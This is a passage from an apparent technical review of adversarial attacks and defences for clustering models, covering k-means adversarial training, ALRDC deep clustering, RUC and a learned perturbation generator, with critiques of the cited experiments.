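At η = 1 it adds 10 and 13 points, which gives the highest robust accuracies in the study. Omari and colleagues plot the clean accuracy of these runs without giving numbers, and cite the plots as evidence that an even mix of clean and perturbed images is important. Robust accuracy was higher without the clean images, so they must mean that leaving those images out lowers clean accuracy or makes the results less stable. The limit from the previous table also applies here, so if clean accuracy is below 84%, worst-case accuracy is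 too.

The longer schedule takes much more computation. At η = 1/2 and β = 40, the algorithm builds 30,000 perturbed images in each round, 1.2 million in total, and refits k-means 40 times. A single round at η = 5/6 needs 50,000 perturbed images and one refit, and its robust accuracy is only 1.6 points lower on MNIST and about 3 points lower on Fashion-MNIST. Omari and colleagues say they preferred η = 1/2 partly to save time, but β affects the amount of computation much more than η does. They don't report a run that combines η = 5/6 with 40 rounds, which seems like the obvious one to try.

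Omari and colleagues repeated the 40-round runs without carrying the centroids over, so each round started afresh. They again show the results only as curves. They conclude that carrying the centroids over clearly stabilised both clean and robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST.

Comparing β = 1 with β = 40 is not a reliable way to measure the effect of gradual training, for several reasons.

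The main confound is that β = 40 also means 40 refits. K-means stops at a local minimum, and small changes to the data between refits can move it out of a poor one. That could improve the result even if the attack never became stronger. A useful control would run 40 refits at $\varepsilon=1$, with a new random choice of images to perturb each time. Refitting to the same data wouldn't work as a control, because k-means doesn't move once it has converged. Another control would use the same 40 budgets in random order. Omari and colleagues report neither control.

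They also compare only two values of β. Each curve follows the successive rounds of a run as the training budget rises from 0 to 1, so the points along it don't represent other values of β. The point at $\varepsilon=0.5$ is the model after 20 of its 40 rounds, trained at half strength and tested at full strength. A run with β = 20 would have reached $\varepsilon=1$ by then, in steps twice as large. We therefore can't tell from the curves whether five or ten rounds would have done as well as 40.

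For the same reason, the curves don't separate the effect of the training attack's strength from that of the number of refits, since both increase from left to right. The runs without carried-over centroids show the effect of the attack budget alone, because each round fits a new model once to images perturbed at a single budget. Exact numbers from those runs would be better evidence about β than the comparison of 1 with 40.

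The size of the test budget is also a problem, because on the likely pixel scale it lets an attacker turn every image grey. Mądry and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier paper on classifiers that reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.7$ and had tested only against FGSM. It applies equally to an accuracy of 80% or 84% at $\varepsilon=1$.

### How a fixed test can mislead

A small invented example shows how adversarial training of k-means can do very well on a fixed test while making the model easier to attack. The example shows only that this is possible, not that it happened in the MNIST experiments.

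Suppose that classes A and B have equally many points on a line, with every A point at 0 and every B point at 1. The training attack moves each point 0.8 towards the other class, so perturbed A points land on 0.8 and perturbed B points on 0.2. Each cluster takes the label of the most common class among its training points.

Ordinary k-means with two clusters puts its centroids at 0 and 1, and the boundary is at 0.5. The fixed attack moves every point across the boundary, so robust accuracy is zero. An attacker who knows the centroids needs to move a point by just over 0.5.

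With η = 1, all training points are at 0.2 or 0.8, and the centroids settle there. The cluster at 0.2 consists of perturbed B points and is labeled B. A clean A point at 0 is nearest to this centroid, so the model assigns it to B. The model gets every clean point wrong and every attacked point right. Adding clusters doesn't help, because the training data contains only two distinct positions.

With η = 1/2 and four clusters, the centroids settle at 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and take classes A, B, A and B. The model now correctly classifies all the clean points and all the points that the fixed attack has moved. But a new boundary lies at 0.1, halfway between the centroids at 0 and 0.2. An adaptive attacker can move an A point from 0 to just past 0.1, and the model assigns it to B.

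| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the fixed attack | Move an adaptive attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, two clusters | 100% | 0% | just over 0.5 |
| η = 1, two clusters | 0% | 100% | none |
| η = 1/2, four clusters | 100% | 100% | just over 0.1 |

The four-cluster model looks perfect on the fixed test, but it is five times as fragile as the undefended model against an attacker who knows the centroids.

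The number of clusters also determines which proportions work. With four clusters, every η strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same result, because there are four groups of points and k-means can put a centroid exactly on each. Only η = 1 removes the clean groups. With two clusters, the centroids are at $0.2\eta$ and $1-0.2\eta$, so the boundary stays at 0.5 for any η. The left-hand cluster contains a share $1-\eta$ of the A points and a share η of the B points. When η exceeds 1/2, the B points outnumber the A points in that cluster, the majority labels flip, and every clean point is misclassified.

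When k-means has more clusters than it needs, clean accuracy therefore collapses only when no clean points remain. With 856 clusters, clean accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST collapsed at some η above 5/6, which is consistent with the example, though other explanations would also fit.

An attack rebuilt against the current centroids after each refit would find the gap at 0.1 immediately, but an attack built on a fixed surrogate can't adapt to it. For real images, Voráček and Hein's linear programs would find such gaps exactly. They used their methods to certify the robustness of nearest prototype classifiers on MNIST, so the calculation is practical at this scale.

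*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) proposed adversarial pruning as a defence for classifiers such as nearest neighbours and random forests. The method preprocesses the training set so that the classes are well separated. Adding perturbed points does the opposite in the one-dimensional example, where the clean classes are 1 apart but the perturbed points bring the nearest points of different classes to within 0.2 of each other. Pruning for a classifier uses labels, so k-means would need a substitute, such as its own cluster assignments.

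It's also possible to avoid choosing a proportion at all. Malik, Kargin and Hassibi (2026), in *Distributionally Robust K-Means Clustering*, build the attacker into the k-means objective:

$$\min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k}\ \max_{Q:\,W_2(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\Big[\min_j\|x-\mu_j\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\hat P$ is the distribution of the training data, and $Q$ is any distribution within a Wasserstein-2 distance $\rho$ of it. The Wasserstein-2 distance is roughly the root mean square distance the points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The attacker could move every point by $\rho$, or only a quarter of the points by $2\rho$. The attacker therefore chooses what proportion of the points to perturb, and the user sets only $\rho$.

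The solution replaces the hard assignment of each point to one cluster with smooth weights. Malik and colleagues found that it improved outlier detection and robustness to noise, which are different from resistance to evasion. Their objective keeps points close to some centroid even in the worst case, but it doesn't require a clean point and its perturbed version to be close to the same centroid.

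### Mixing proportions in classifiers

Supervised adversarial training has long used an even split of clean and perturbed images, though nobody seems to have picked it for a strong reason. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the clean and FGSM losses equally, so every training image counted once clean and once perturbed. They describe this weighting as an initial guess that worked well enough for them not to explore other values.

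Kurakin and colleagues replaced half of the images in each batch with perturbed versions, as the k-means algorithm does by default, but gave each perturbed image a weight of 0.3 in the loss. The perturbed half therefore had 23% of the batch's total weight. The k-means algorithm weights all images equally, so perturbed images have considerably more influence when η = 1/2.

They also tested other proportions on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The attack used in both training and testing took one gradient step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The robust accuracies here are for ε = 16 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

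| Perturbed images per batch of 32 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Perturbing four images per batch achieved most of the gain in robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. Beyond 16, robust accuracy hardly changed and clean accuracy kept falling slowly, so Kurakin and colleagues chose 16.

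Unlike k-means, these networks didn't collapse when every training image was perturbed. One reason may be that ε was chosen randomly, with small values more likely. Under the formula used to choose ε, about a fifth of the perturbed images differed from the originals by less than 2 of the 255 levels per pixel, so even a batch with no clean images contained several that were nearly clean. In contrast, the k-means run with η = 1 and β = 1 perturbed every image at full strength.

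That can't be the whole explanation, because Mądry and colleagues trained only on PGD examples with a fixed budget, and their networks still did well on clean images. Clean accuracy was 98.8% on MNIST, compared with 99.2% after ordinary training, and 87.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2%. The labels probably make much of the difference. Unlike k-means, a supervised network has a loss that penalises it for assigning a perturbed "7" to any other class, and a flexible enough network can learn a boundary that keeps the image's whole neighbourhood on the right side.

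The model's flexibility also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every image, even though they could learn to classify clean images accurately.

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found much stronger evidence against training on clean images. They trained a 152-layer network on ImageNet using PGD with 30 iterations and tested it using PGD with 2,000. Training on both the clean and perturbed form of each image gave a robust accuracy of 20.9%. They then gradually removed the clean images, and robust accuracy was highest, at 39.2%, when none were left.

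Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch. Clean and perturbed images produce very different means and variances, so estimates from a mixture fit neither. When the two groups had separate normalisation layers, robust accuracy reached 38.3% with all the clean images still in training, so the clean images themselves did little harm. However, someone using the network has to choose one set of layers for each new image without knowing whether an attacker has altered it.

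K-means has no normalisation layers, so this result doesn't support η = 1 in clustering. If anything, k-means with many clusters resembles the network with separate layers, because it can keep some centroids for clean images and others for perturbed ones. It assigns a new image to the nearest centroid of either kind, and the one-dimensional example shows that an attacker may be able to exploit this assignment.

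These studies may appear to disagree about the best proportion largely because their tests differed. Kurakin and colleagues varied the proportion using a one-step attack. Against an iterated version of that attack at ε = 16, their adversarially trained network was only 1.5% accurate, compared with 0.7% for an undefended one. When Xie and Yuille increased the number of attack iterations from 10 to 2,000, accuracy levelled off only for the network trained without clean images, and kept falling for the networks trained on a mixture through shared normalisation layers. A ranking of proportions against a weak attack may therefore not hold against a strong one, and the k-means results for η all come from a single transferred attack.

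Recent work on classifiers still treats the proportion as something to tune. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) mixes clean images with images perturbed at N different budgets. Each training image stays clean with probability $M/(M+N)$, and otherwise every budget is equally likely. On CIFAR-10, raising M from 1 to 2 increased a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 92.1% to 92.8% and its robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 from 43.5% to 44.9%. In a larger network, clean accuracy rose from 94.2% to 94.6%, but robust accuracy fell from 48.3% to 46.6%. The paper recommends a moderate bias towards clean images. The differences are small, and robust accuracy moved in opposite directions in the two networks, so I wouldn't expect the best value to carry over from one network to another, let alone to k-means.

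### Adversarial training in a simulated fog-computing network

Fog computing runs tasks on machines close to the devices that request them, which avoids the delay of sending everything to a distant data centre. In a March 2026 paper, Salmi and Bogucka simulated a fog network in which an attack raised the share of tasks dropped for being late or having too many errors from 6% to 38%. Adversarial training brought it back to 6%.

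The system usually assigns each new task to the nearest existing centroid. When the new tasks no longer fit the clusters well, it reruns k-means on old and new tasks together. The attack begins as evasion and becomes poisoning, because the demanding tasks that the attacker moved into a weak machine's cluster are included in the next clustering and shift the centroids.

The machines ran at about 71% of capacity before the attack and at 100% during it. With the defence, utilisation returned to roughly 98% of its original level.

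Salmi and Bogucka report neither the value of η nor the number of PGD iterations, and anyone repeating the work would need both. Their formula for the computation the defence requires multiplies the number of perturbations by the number of features, clusters and PGD iterations, but it can't be evaluated because two of those four numbers are missing.

The paper also doesn't explain how the perturbed tasks change the model. The method could recompute the centroids as averages, adjust them by gradient descent or train a separate classifier on the cluster indices, and these could have very different effects. The size of the training perturbations is unclear too, because the paper gives a maximum of 0.001 under one symbol and 0.04 under another. The attacker's limit is 0.04, so if the smaller value is correct, the defence would have trained on perturbations 40 times weaker than the attack.

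With three levels for each of the five features, the paper's formula gives $3^5=243$ clusters. Each batch contained between 100 and 1,000 tasks, so a single batch would provide at most about four tasks per cluster on average, compared with about 70 images per cluster for k-means on MNIST. The smallest batches couldn't fill all the clusters. In a cluster of four, altering one task moves the centroid by a quarter of the distance the task moved, so the choice of η could matter a great deal.

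The drop rate is also an indirect measure of robustness. A small task sent to an unnecessarily powerful machine wastes capacity but still finishes on time. A defence could therefore reduce the drop rate by shifting the boundaries slightly in favour of the stronger machines, without making the assignments more stable. Salmi and Bogucka don't report how often an attack still changed a task's cluster, which would show whether this happened. They note that their tasks were spread uniformly and that the clusters lay very close together, which made the attack more effective than it would be on well-separated data.

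They report no adaptive attack on the hardened system. Adversarial training presumably moves the boundaries, so a fair test would let the attacker probe for them again.

The attack could also be stronger. Raising $\tau$, the weight on the distance from the original centroid, from 1/2 to 1 would make the gradient point exactly along the line between the two centroids, the shortest way across the boundary between them. With $\tau=1/2$, a task off this line also moves sideways, which uses up part of a budget of only 0.04.

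## Deep clustering trained on perturbed embeddings

Deep clustering groups embeddings rather than raw pixels, so a defender can perturb the embedding instead of the image. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2020) did this in *Adversarial Learning for Robust Deep Clustering* with a method called ALRDC.

### Encoder, decoder and clustering layers

The model consists of an encoder, a decoder and clustering layers, all trained together. The encoder turns an image $x$ into an embedding $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an image $\tilde x$ that should resemble $x$. The clustering layers turn $z$ into cluster probabilities $y$, and the model assigns $x$ to the most probable cluster.

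The decoder plays no part in that final assignment. According to *Adversarial Deep Embedded Clustering* (2019), most methods keep one because the clustering layers, without labels, learn from the model's own guesses, and wrong guesses can mislead the encoder. A decoder helps because it can rebuild an image from its embedding only if the embedding has kept the main ways in which images differ. However, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2019) argue in *Deep Spectral Clustering using Dual Autoencoder Network* that the reconstruction loss has little to do with how well the embeddings separate.

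Models of this kind differ mainly in their clustering loss. DEC trains the autoencoder first and then adjusts the embeddings to sharpen the clusters. IDEC, its successor, keeps the reconstruction loss during that second stage. VaDE treats the embeddings as a mixture of bell-shaped clouds, one per cluster. The basic network for ALRDC is close to VaDE and minimises

$$L_C=\mathbb E_x\Big[-\log q(x|z)+\sum_y p(y|z)\log\frac{p(z|x)}{q(z|y)}+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|z)\,\|\,q(y)\big)\Big]$$

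Here $p$ describes what the encoder and clustering layers output, and $q$ describes how clusters generate embeddings and embeddings generate images. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The sum over $y$ pulls each embedding towards its own cluster. The last term pulls the cluster probabilities towards a uniform distribution, which discourages the model from putting all the images in one cluster.

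In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Adversarial Learning for Robust Deep Clustering* (2020), one reviewer called this loss ill-defined and couldn't follow its derivation. The meta-review judged the method sound but hard to reproduce from the details given. The objection to the loss does little to weaken the defence, which works with any clustering loss in place of $L_C$.

### The attack on the embedding

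A separate attack network produces a perturbation $\delta$ for each embedding. The decoder and clustering layers then process $\hat z=z+\delta$ and output a picture $\hat x$ and cluster probabilities $\hat y$. With the clustering model fixed, the attack network learns to minimise

$$L_A=\|\tilde x-\hat x\|_F^2+\beta\,\|\delta\|_p+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i^{\top}\hat y_i$$

(This $\beta$ is a weight and has nothing to do with the number of training rounds in k-means.)

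The first term ensures that the perturbed embedding decodes to nearly the same image as the original embedding. This serves the same purpose as requiring the perturbation to be imperceptible in an attack on images. The second term keeps the perturbation small.

The third term changes which cluster the image is assigned to. It multiplies each cluster's clean probability by its perturbed probability and adds up the products. With two clusters and clean probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), the sum is 0.82 if the perturbation changes nothing and 0.18 if it reverses the probabilities. For an image split evenly between the two, the sum is 0.5 whatever the attack does. The attack can therefore lower the sum most for images that the model assigns confidently but whose embeddings lie close to a cluster boundary.

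This method has no perturbation budget. The size of $\delta$ depends on the balance between $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so it can differ between models. An earlier method for clustering short texts, described in *Attentive Representation Learning with Adversarial Training for Short Text Clustering* (2019), perturbs the vectors that represent the clusters by at most ε each and discards the perturbations after training.

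One NeurIPS reviewer asked how to choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$ without labels. Yang and colleagues fix $\beta$, raise $\gamma$ until the cluster assignments suddenly start to change a lot, and use that value of $\gamma$. In principle this needs no labels, because the third term of the loss already measures the change.

### The defence

The defence adds a discriminator $T$, a network that receives a picture, a list of cluster probabilities and an embedding, and judges whether they belong together. With $\sigma$ turning its score into a probability, the loss is

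$$\begin{aligned}L_D=\ &\mathbb E\big[-\log\sigma(T((\hat x,\hat y),z))-\log(1-\sigma(T((\hat x_t,\hat y_t),z)))\big]\\ &+\mathbb E\big[-\log\sigma(T((\tilde x,y),\hat z))-\log(1-\sigma(T((\tilde x_t,y_t),\hat z)))\big]+\lambda L_C\end{aligned}$$

The top line pairs the clean embedding $z$ with the picture and clusters produced from its perturbed version. The discriminator should accept this pair and reject the same embedding paired with the outputs for another image $t$, drawn at random from the batch. The bottom line does the reverse, pairing the perturbed embedding with the clean picture and clusters. The clustering model trains along with the discriminator, so it learns to produce outputs that make the correct pairs easy to recognise. The term $\lambda L_C$ retains the original clustering objective. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda=1$ and found little difference between 0.1 and 1.

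The loss has no term that compares $y$ with $\hat y$ directly, unlike TRADES, which has a stability term for this. Since the attack barely changes the picture, the discriminator could in principle match pairs by the picture alone, without using the clusters. The results suggest that the assignments still become consistent, at least under the perturbations used in training.

Training starts from a model already fitted with $L_C$ and alternates between two steps. The attack network first trains until it converges while the clustering model stays fixed, and then the model and discriminator train until they converge while the attack network stays fixed. Training uses every item in both clean and perturbed form, so there is no proportion of adversarial examples to choose. The trained attack network produces each perturbation in one pass, without iterating on each example. Yang and colleagues don't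 give the number of alternations.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) took the same approach in *Adversarially Robust Deep Multi-View Clustering*, for data in which each item has several descriptions, or views. They designed an attack that disrupts how the views agree with and complement each other, then trained their model against it.

### Results before and after a fresh attack

Yang and colleagues tested three networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. One was the basic network, another added a term to increase the information each embedding carries about its image, and the graph-based network added a penalty for giving different cluster probabilities to near neighbours. They measured accuracy by matching clusters one-to-one with the true classes. Because they pooled the training and test images, the accuracies are for images the models had trained on.

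The table gives clustering accuracy in per cent with 64-dimensional embeddings. "Old attack" means the perturbations from the defence training, and "fresh attack" means a new attack network trained on the defended model with the same settings.

| Dataset and network | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Defended, clean | Defended, old attack | Defended, fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
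| MNIST, basic | 85.7 | 77.5 | 86.8 | 87.1 | 80.2 |
| MNIST, information term | 90.2 | 81.7 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 84.5 |
| MNIST, graph-based | 95.3 | 88.2 | 98.2 | 98.5 | 92.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, basic | 60.6 | 56.0 | 61.8 | 62.3 | 58.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, information term | 65.4 | 58.5 | 66.3 | 66.4 | 60.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, graph-based | 67.2 | 64.3 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 65.4 |

Under the fresh attack, which adapts to the defended model, the basic network's accuracy on MNIST falls to 80.2%. This figure should be compared with 77.5%, because in both cases the attack network trained on the model under test. The defence is fully effective against the old attack, and the basic network is even slightly more accurate on perturbed MNIST embeddings than on clean ones. However, this is a weaker test, because the model had just trained to convergence against the same frozen attack network and only had to neutralise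 the perturbations that network produces.

The fresh attack lowered the defended network's clean accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 8.2 points before the defence. It also needed larger perturbations, with distortion relative to the size of the embedding rising from 1.06 to 1.52. The improvement would probably look bigger if the perturbations were the same size, but without a fixed budget the two attacks can't be compared exactly. For the graph-based network on MNIST, the accuracy loss fell from 7.1 to 6.1 points while the distortion rose from 1.02 to 1.85. For the network with the information term, the accuracy loss grew from 8.5 to 9.4 points.

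The results are less favourable when measured by NMI. The basic network on MNIST had an NMI of 75.5% under the original attack and 75.4% when the defended version was attacked afresh. For the graph-based network on Fashion-MNIST, NMI fell from 63.8% to 60.6%. The defence made these models harder to attack in that the attack used larger perturbations, but the resulting clusters were no better.

Even the fresh attack isn't the strongest possible one, because it still has to preserve the decoded picture. An attacker who can tamper with stored embeddings would have no reason to preserve it.

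### Why clean accuracy rises

All six defended networks in the table are more accurate on clean data than they were without the defense. Yang and colleagues also applied the method to three existing models. On MNIST, IDEC improved the most, from 87.4% to 95.2%, while VaDE rose from 94.3% to 96.7% and the team's own 2019 model from 97.5% to 98.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, the gains were between 1 and 2 points.

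IDEC's accuracy under attack on MNIST rose from 77.5% to 95.2%, but the paper reports no new attack on these three models. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack failed even without a defence, raising IDEC's accuracy from 58.3% to 59.8% and VaDE's from 61.3% to 62.4%.

They attribute the gain in clean accuracy to the defence pushing embeddings away from the boundaries, which separates the clusters more clearly. Suppose a boundary runs through a dense group of embeddings that are all sevens. Small perturbations carry many of them across, and the model can make their assignments stable only by moving the whole group to one side. Accuracy then rises because the group belongs to one class. If the group were a mixture of fours and nines, moving it would make the assignments just as stable but no more correct.

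As evidence, Yang and colleagues offer the higher accuracy and two-dimensional maps of the embeddings, in which the clusters look further apart after the defence. But such maps can exaggerate gaps, and the higher accuracy is the result that needs explaining. The larger perturbations in the fresh attack are better evidence, because they suggest that the boundaries are further away.

It's less clear how much of the gain comes from the attack. In their 2019 paper, Yang and colleagues multiplied the embeddings by random noise and trained the decoder to give similar images with and without it. That alone raised clean accuracy on MNIST from 77.6% to 84.1%. For ALRDC, they also ran the defence on MNIST with random noise in place of the learned perturbations. They report that learned perturbations improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack more than random noise did, because random noise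 seldom finds the unstable embeddings. They show these results only as curves.

The discriminator may also help by itself. In the 2019 experiments, adding a term that rewards information shared between image and embedding, estimated with a similar discriminator, raised clean accuracy from 77.6% to 83.5%. Running the ALRDC defence without perturbation would separate the discriminator's effect from the perturbation's, but Yang and colleagues don't report such a run.

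### Attackers who can change only the image

An attacker who supplies images can't choose $\delta$ in the embedding. The perturbation has to pass through the encoder, which may shrink it or enlarge it. Suppose an embedding lies at a distance $r$ from the nearest cluster boundary, and the encoder $h$ satisfies

$$\|h(x+\delta_x)-h(x)\|\le L\,\|\delta_x\|$$

for every small change $\delta_x$ to the image. Then no image perturbation smaller than $r/L$ can change the cluster.

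ALRDC is meant to increase $r$, but nothing in its loss limits $L$, and the encoder trains only on clean images during the defence. If $r$ doubled while $L$ tripled, the guaranteed radius in the image would shrink by a third. If the encoder simply doubled all its embeddings, $r$ and $L$ would both double and the guaranteed radius would not change. The attack network may also reach embeddings that do not correspond to any image, and protection against those does not help against an attacker who perturbs images.

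Supervised experiments show that robustness to latent perturbations and robustness to pixel perturbations can differ widely. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) perturbed the latent codes from which an image generator builds pictures, then trained classifiers on the resulting pictures. The pixel attack was PGD with 50 iterations and a budget of 4/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the pixel attack |
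|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% |
| Perturbed codes, one-step attack | 80.8% | 0.03% |
| Perturbed codes, five-step attack | 78.1% | 0.25% |
| Perturbed pixels | 73.3% | 38.9% |
| Both codes and pixels | 78.0% | 37.9% |

Training on perturbed codes improved clean accuracy but gave almost no protection against changes to pixels. The gain in clean accuracy fits an earlier argument by Stutz and colleagues, summarised in *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021), that training against such perturbations improves generalisation. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the perturbations reached the classifier as images, whereas in ALRDC they bypass the encoder, so there is even less reason to expect protection against altered images.

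Yang and colleagues don't report an attack on the images. Chhabra and colleagues, whose learned attack alters images, left ALRDC out of their main tests. They noted that it protects only a latent space, which most of the models they studied don't have. They also noted that it did not work well in early experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or STL-10, a set of larger colour photographs, but they gave no figures and didn't specify whether the clustering or the robustness was poor.

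The *Supplementary Material for "Adversarial Learning for Robust Deep Clustering"* (2020), by Yang and colleagues, reports good results on STL-10 that seem to conflict with this, but the inputs were features that ResNet-50, a 50-layer recognition network, had already extracted from the photographs. An attack on the photographs themselves would have to pass through ResNet-50 first, and ALRDC doesn't train that network. With these features as inputs, the defence raised the basic network's accuracy from 84.7% to 87.4% on clean data, and from 78.1% under the original attack to 82.1% under a fresh one. The graph-based network improved from 80.0% under the original attack to 90.5% under the fresh one, the largest such gain reported with 64-dimensional embeddings.

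Much of deep clustering now works similarly, on features from large pre-trained encoders. In *VLM4Cluster*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared 17 clustering methods on such features, but did not include ALRDC. They fitted each method to clean images and tested it on images with pixel changes of up to 8/255. Among the methods that use only images, the best average accuracy under attack was 47.3% over 15 datasets. Several methods that also use text scored higher, but generally lost a similar share of their clean accuracy.

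If the encoder is frozen, $L$ can't grow, so any increase in $r$ would also increase the guaranteed radius in the image. But the embeddings can't move either, so training on perturbed embeddings could only redraw the boundaries between them, whereas Yang and colleagues attribute the method's success to moving the embeddings away from the boundaries.

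## Deep clustering tested against a learned attack

Clustering models usually receive images rather than embeddings from their users, so a useful defence has to work when an attacker alters the image. In 2022, Chhabra and colleagues tested six deep clustering models against such attacks, using a neural network that learns to produce the perturbations. The six included RUC, which they considered the best robust model available.

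### How RUC retrains a clustering network

Park, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Unsupervised Image Clustering With Robust Learning*, designed RUC as an add-on for existing clustering models. It treats a model's clusters as labels, some of them wrong, and trains a new network on them. It worked best when combined with SCAN, which learns embeddings and then groups images whose embeddings are close together.

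RUC first selects which labels to keep as reliable. One rule accepts a label if the original model gave it a probability above 0.99. Another finds the image's 100 nearest neighbours in the embedding space of a separate encoder and accepts the label if it matches the most common label among them. A hybrid rule requires both. Park and colleagues call the selected images "clean", which refers to their labels and not to the absence of adversarial perturbations.

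The new network then learns from the trusted images as if people had labelled them, and from the remaining images without their labels. Three techniques limit the damage from labels that are still wrong:

- RUC blends pairs of images and their labels. An image made of 70% ship and 30% truck gets a label split in the same proportions.
- It smooths the labels. With ten clusters and the default setting, the assigned cluster gets a probability of 0.5 instead of 1, and each of the other nine gets about 0.06.
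- It trains two networks side by side, and each helps to correct the labels that the other learns from.

RUC raised SCAN's accuracy under one-to-one matching from 88.7% to 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.4% to 86.7% on STL-10. It also made the network less confident. SCAN's probabilities for misclassified STL-10 images were mostly close to 1, while RUC's were spread between about 0.6 and 0.8.

### RUC does not train on adversarial examples

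Park and colleagues trained RUC on images that they had cropped, flipped, blended, rotated or recoloured at random. No step of their algorithm searches for a change that misleads the network, so Chhabra and colleagues are wrong to class RUC as adversarial retraining. The earlier description of RUC as a method that uses adversarial training follows Chhabra and colleagues' account and is also wrong. The "robust learning" in Park and colleagues' title means learning that tolerates wrong labels.

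The RUC paper uses adversarial examples only for testing. It applies FGSM and a five-step iterative version of FGSM to STL-10 images, and plots the results as curves without giving exact numbers. Under both attacks, RUC kept more of its accuracy than SCAN alone. Other methods that, like RUC, blend images did better than methods that don't, but not as well as RUC.

Park and colleagues attribute the robustness mainly to label smoothing, which they say makes the network less confident and shrinks the gradients that an attacker follows. That explanation is incomplete. Suppose a model with two clusters computes a score $m(x)$ and assigns each image by the sign of its score. Halving every score makes the model less confident and changes the size of its gradients, but every assignment stays the same. The sign of each gradient also stays the same, and FGSM uses only the sign, so the attack would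 produce the same images and succeed on the same ones. If smoothing did help, it must also have moved the boundaries between clusters.

RUC did well against FGSM and five iterations of I-FGSM but failed against a stronger attack. Whatever the reason, this shows that a good result against the weaker attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to stronger ones. It is not a test of adversarial training.

### A generator that learns to change the clusters

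The attack by Chhabra and colleagues trains a generator $G$, a network that receives an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$. Write $M(x)$ for the cluster probabilities that the target model returns. A discriminator $D$ learns to tell perturbed images from genuine ones and outputs the probability that an image is genuine. With the signs rearranged, the generator minimises

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\log\big(1-D(x+G(x))\big)-\alpha_a\,\|M(x)-M(x+G(x))\|+\alpha_c\max\{\|G(x)\|-\varepsilon,\,0\}\Big]$$

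The first term rewards images that the discriminator classifies as real. The second rewards a large change in the cluster probabilities, and the third penalises perturbations whose Euclidean norm exceeds ε. The weights $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_c$ balance the three terms, none of which uses true labels.

Unlike in PGD, a perturbation can exceed ε if the extra change in the clusters outweighs the penalty.

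The attacker doesn't need to know which clustering model is in use, but does need the model's training data and the probabilities it outputs. Training the generator against SCAN on CIFAR-10 took 3,100 queries of 256 images each, or nearly 800,000 images. Chhabra and colleagues consider such query counts minimal and comparable to those of attacks on classifiers. Once trained, the generator can perturb new images of the same kind without further queries.

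The attack may not be truly black-box. To train the generator by gradient descent, the attacker needs to know how the cluster probabilities change with each pixel, which can't be determined from the probabilities alone. The main text doesn't explain how the attacker gets this information. If it came from the target model's gradients, the attacker had more access than the stated threat model allows. The attack would then be less realistic for an outsider but just as suitable for testing a defence, since a defence should withstand an attacker with full access.

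### Accuracy before and after the attack

The generator greatly reduced the clustering accuracy of both SCAN and RUC on all three datasets.

| Dataset | SCAN, clean | SCAN, attacked | RUC, clean | RUC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| STL-10 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.30 |

On CIFAR-10, RUC scored 8 points higher than SCAN before the attack and 15 points lower after it. On the other two datasets, RUC scored 12 and 8 points higher than SCAN after the attack. The CIFAR-10 reversal is weaker evidence than the 15-point gap suggests, because the two models had almost the same NMI after the attack (0.26 for RUC and 0.27 for SCAN).

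RUC's NMI on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.83 to 0.26 under the attack, so the clusters lost most of their information about the classes. If the attack had only swapped whole clusters, NMI would have stayed high.

The table doesn't compare the two models under perturbations of equal size. Chhabra and colleagues give the settings, including ε, in an appendix, and even a shared ε wouldn't guarantee equal perturbations, because the loss only discourages large ones. For STL-10, they plot performance against perturbation size. RUC generally needed larger perturbations than the other models before its performance fell, although these still didn't add much visible noise. As the perturbation limit rose further, the scores of all the models approached zero.

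That plot is better evidence about RUC than the table, and it partly supports Park and colleagues. Their retraining seems to make the model somewhat harder to attack on STL-10, even though it uses no adversarial examples. We can't tell which part of RUC is responsible.

The comparison with SCAN has another weakness. Park and colleagues measured 88.7% accuracy for SCAN on CIFAR-10, but Chhabra and colleagues started from 82%, possibly because they used a different version or training run. RUC also replaces the original encoder with a newly trained one before retraining begins, so retraining is not the only difference between the two models.

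The four remaining models had no defence, and some of them did better than RUC. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 0.44 for MiCE, 0.41 for NNM and 0.36 for SPICE, while CC fell to 0.10. On STL-10, MiCE again did better than RUC, at 0.43 against 0.30, although its accuracy before the attack was only 0.62. RUC did best only on CIFAR-100.

An attacker may not need to query the model they want to mislead. Images built against RUC also worked well against the other models, except for CC on the two CIFAR datasets. Images also transferred poorly between SPICE and CC, in both directions. Chhabra and colleagues leave the reason open.

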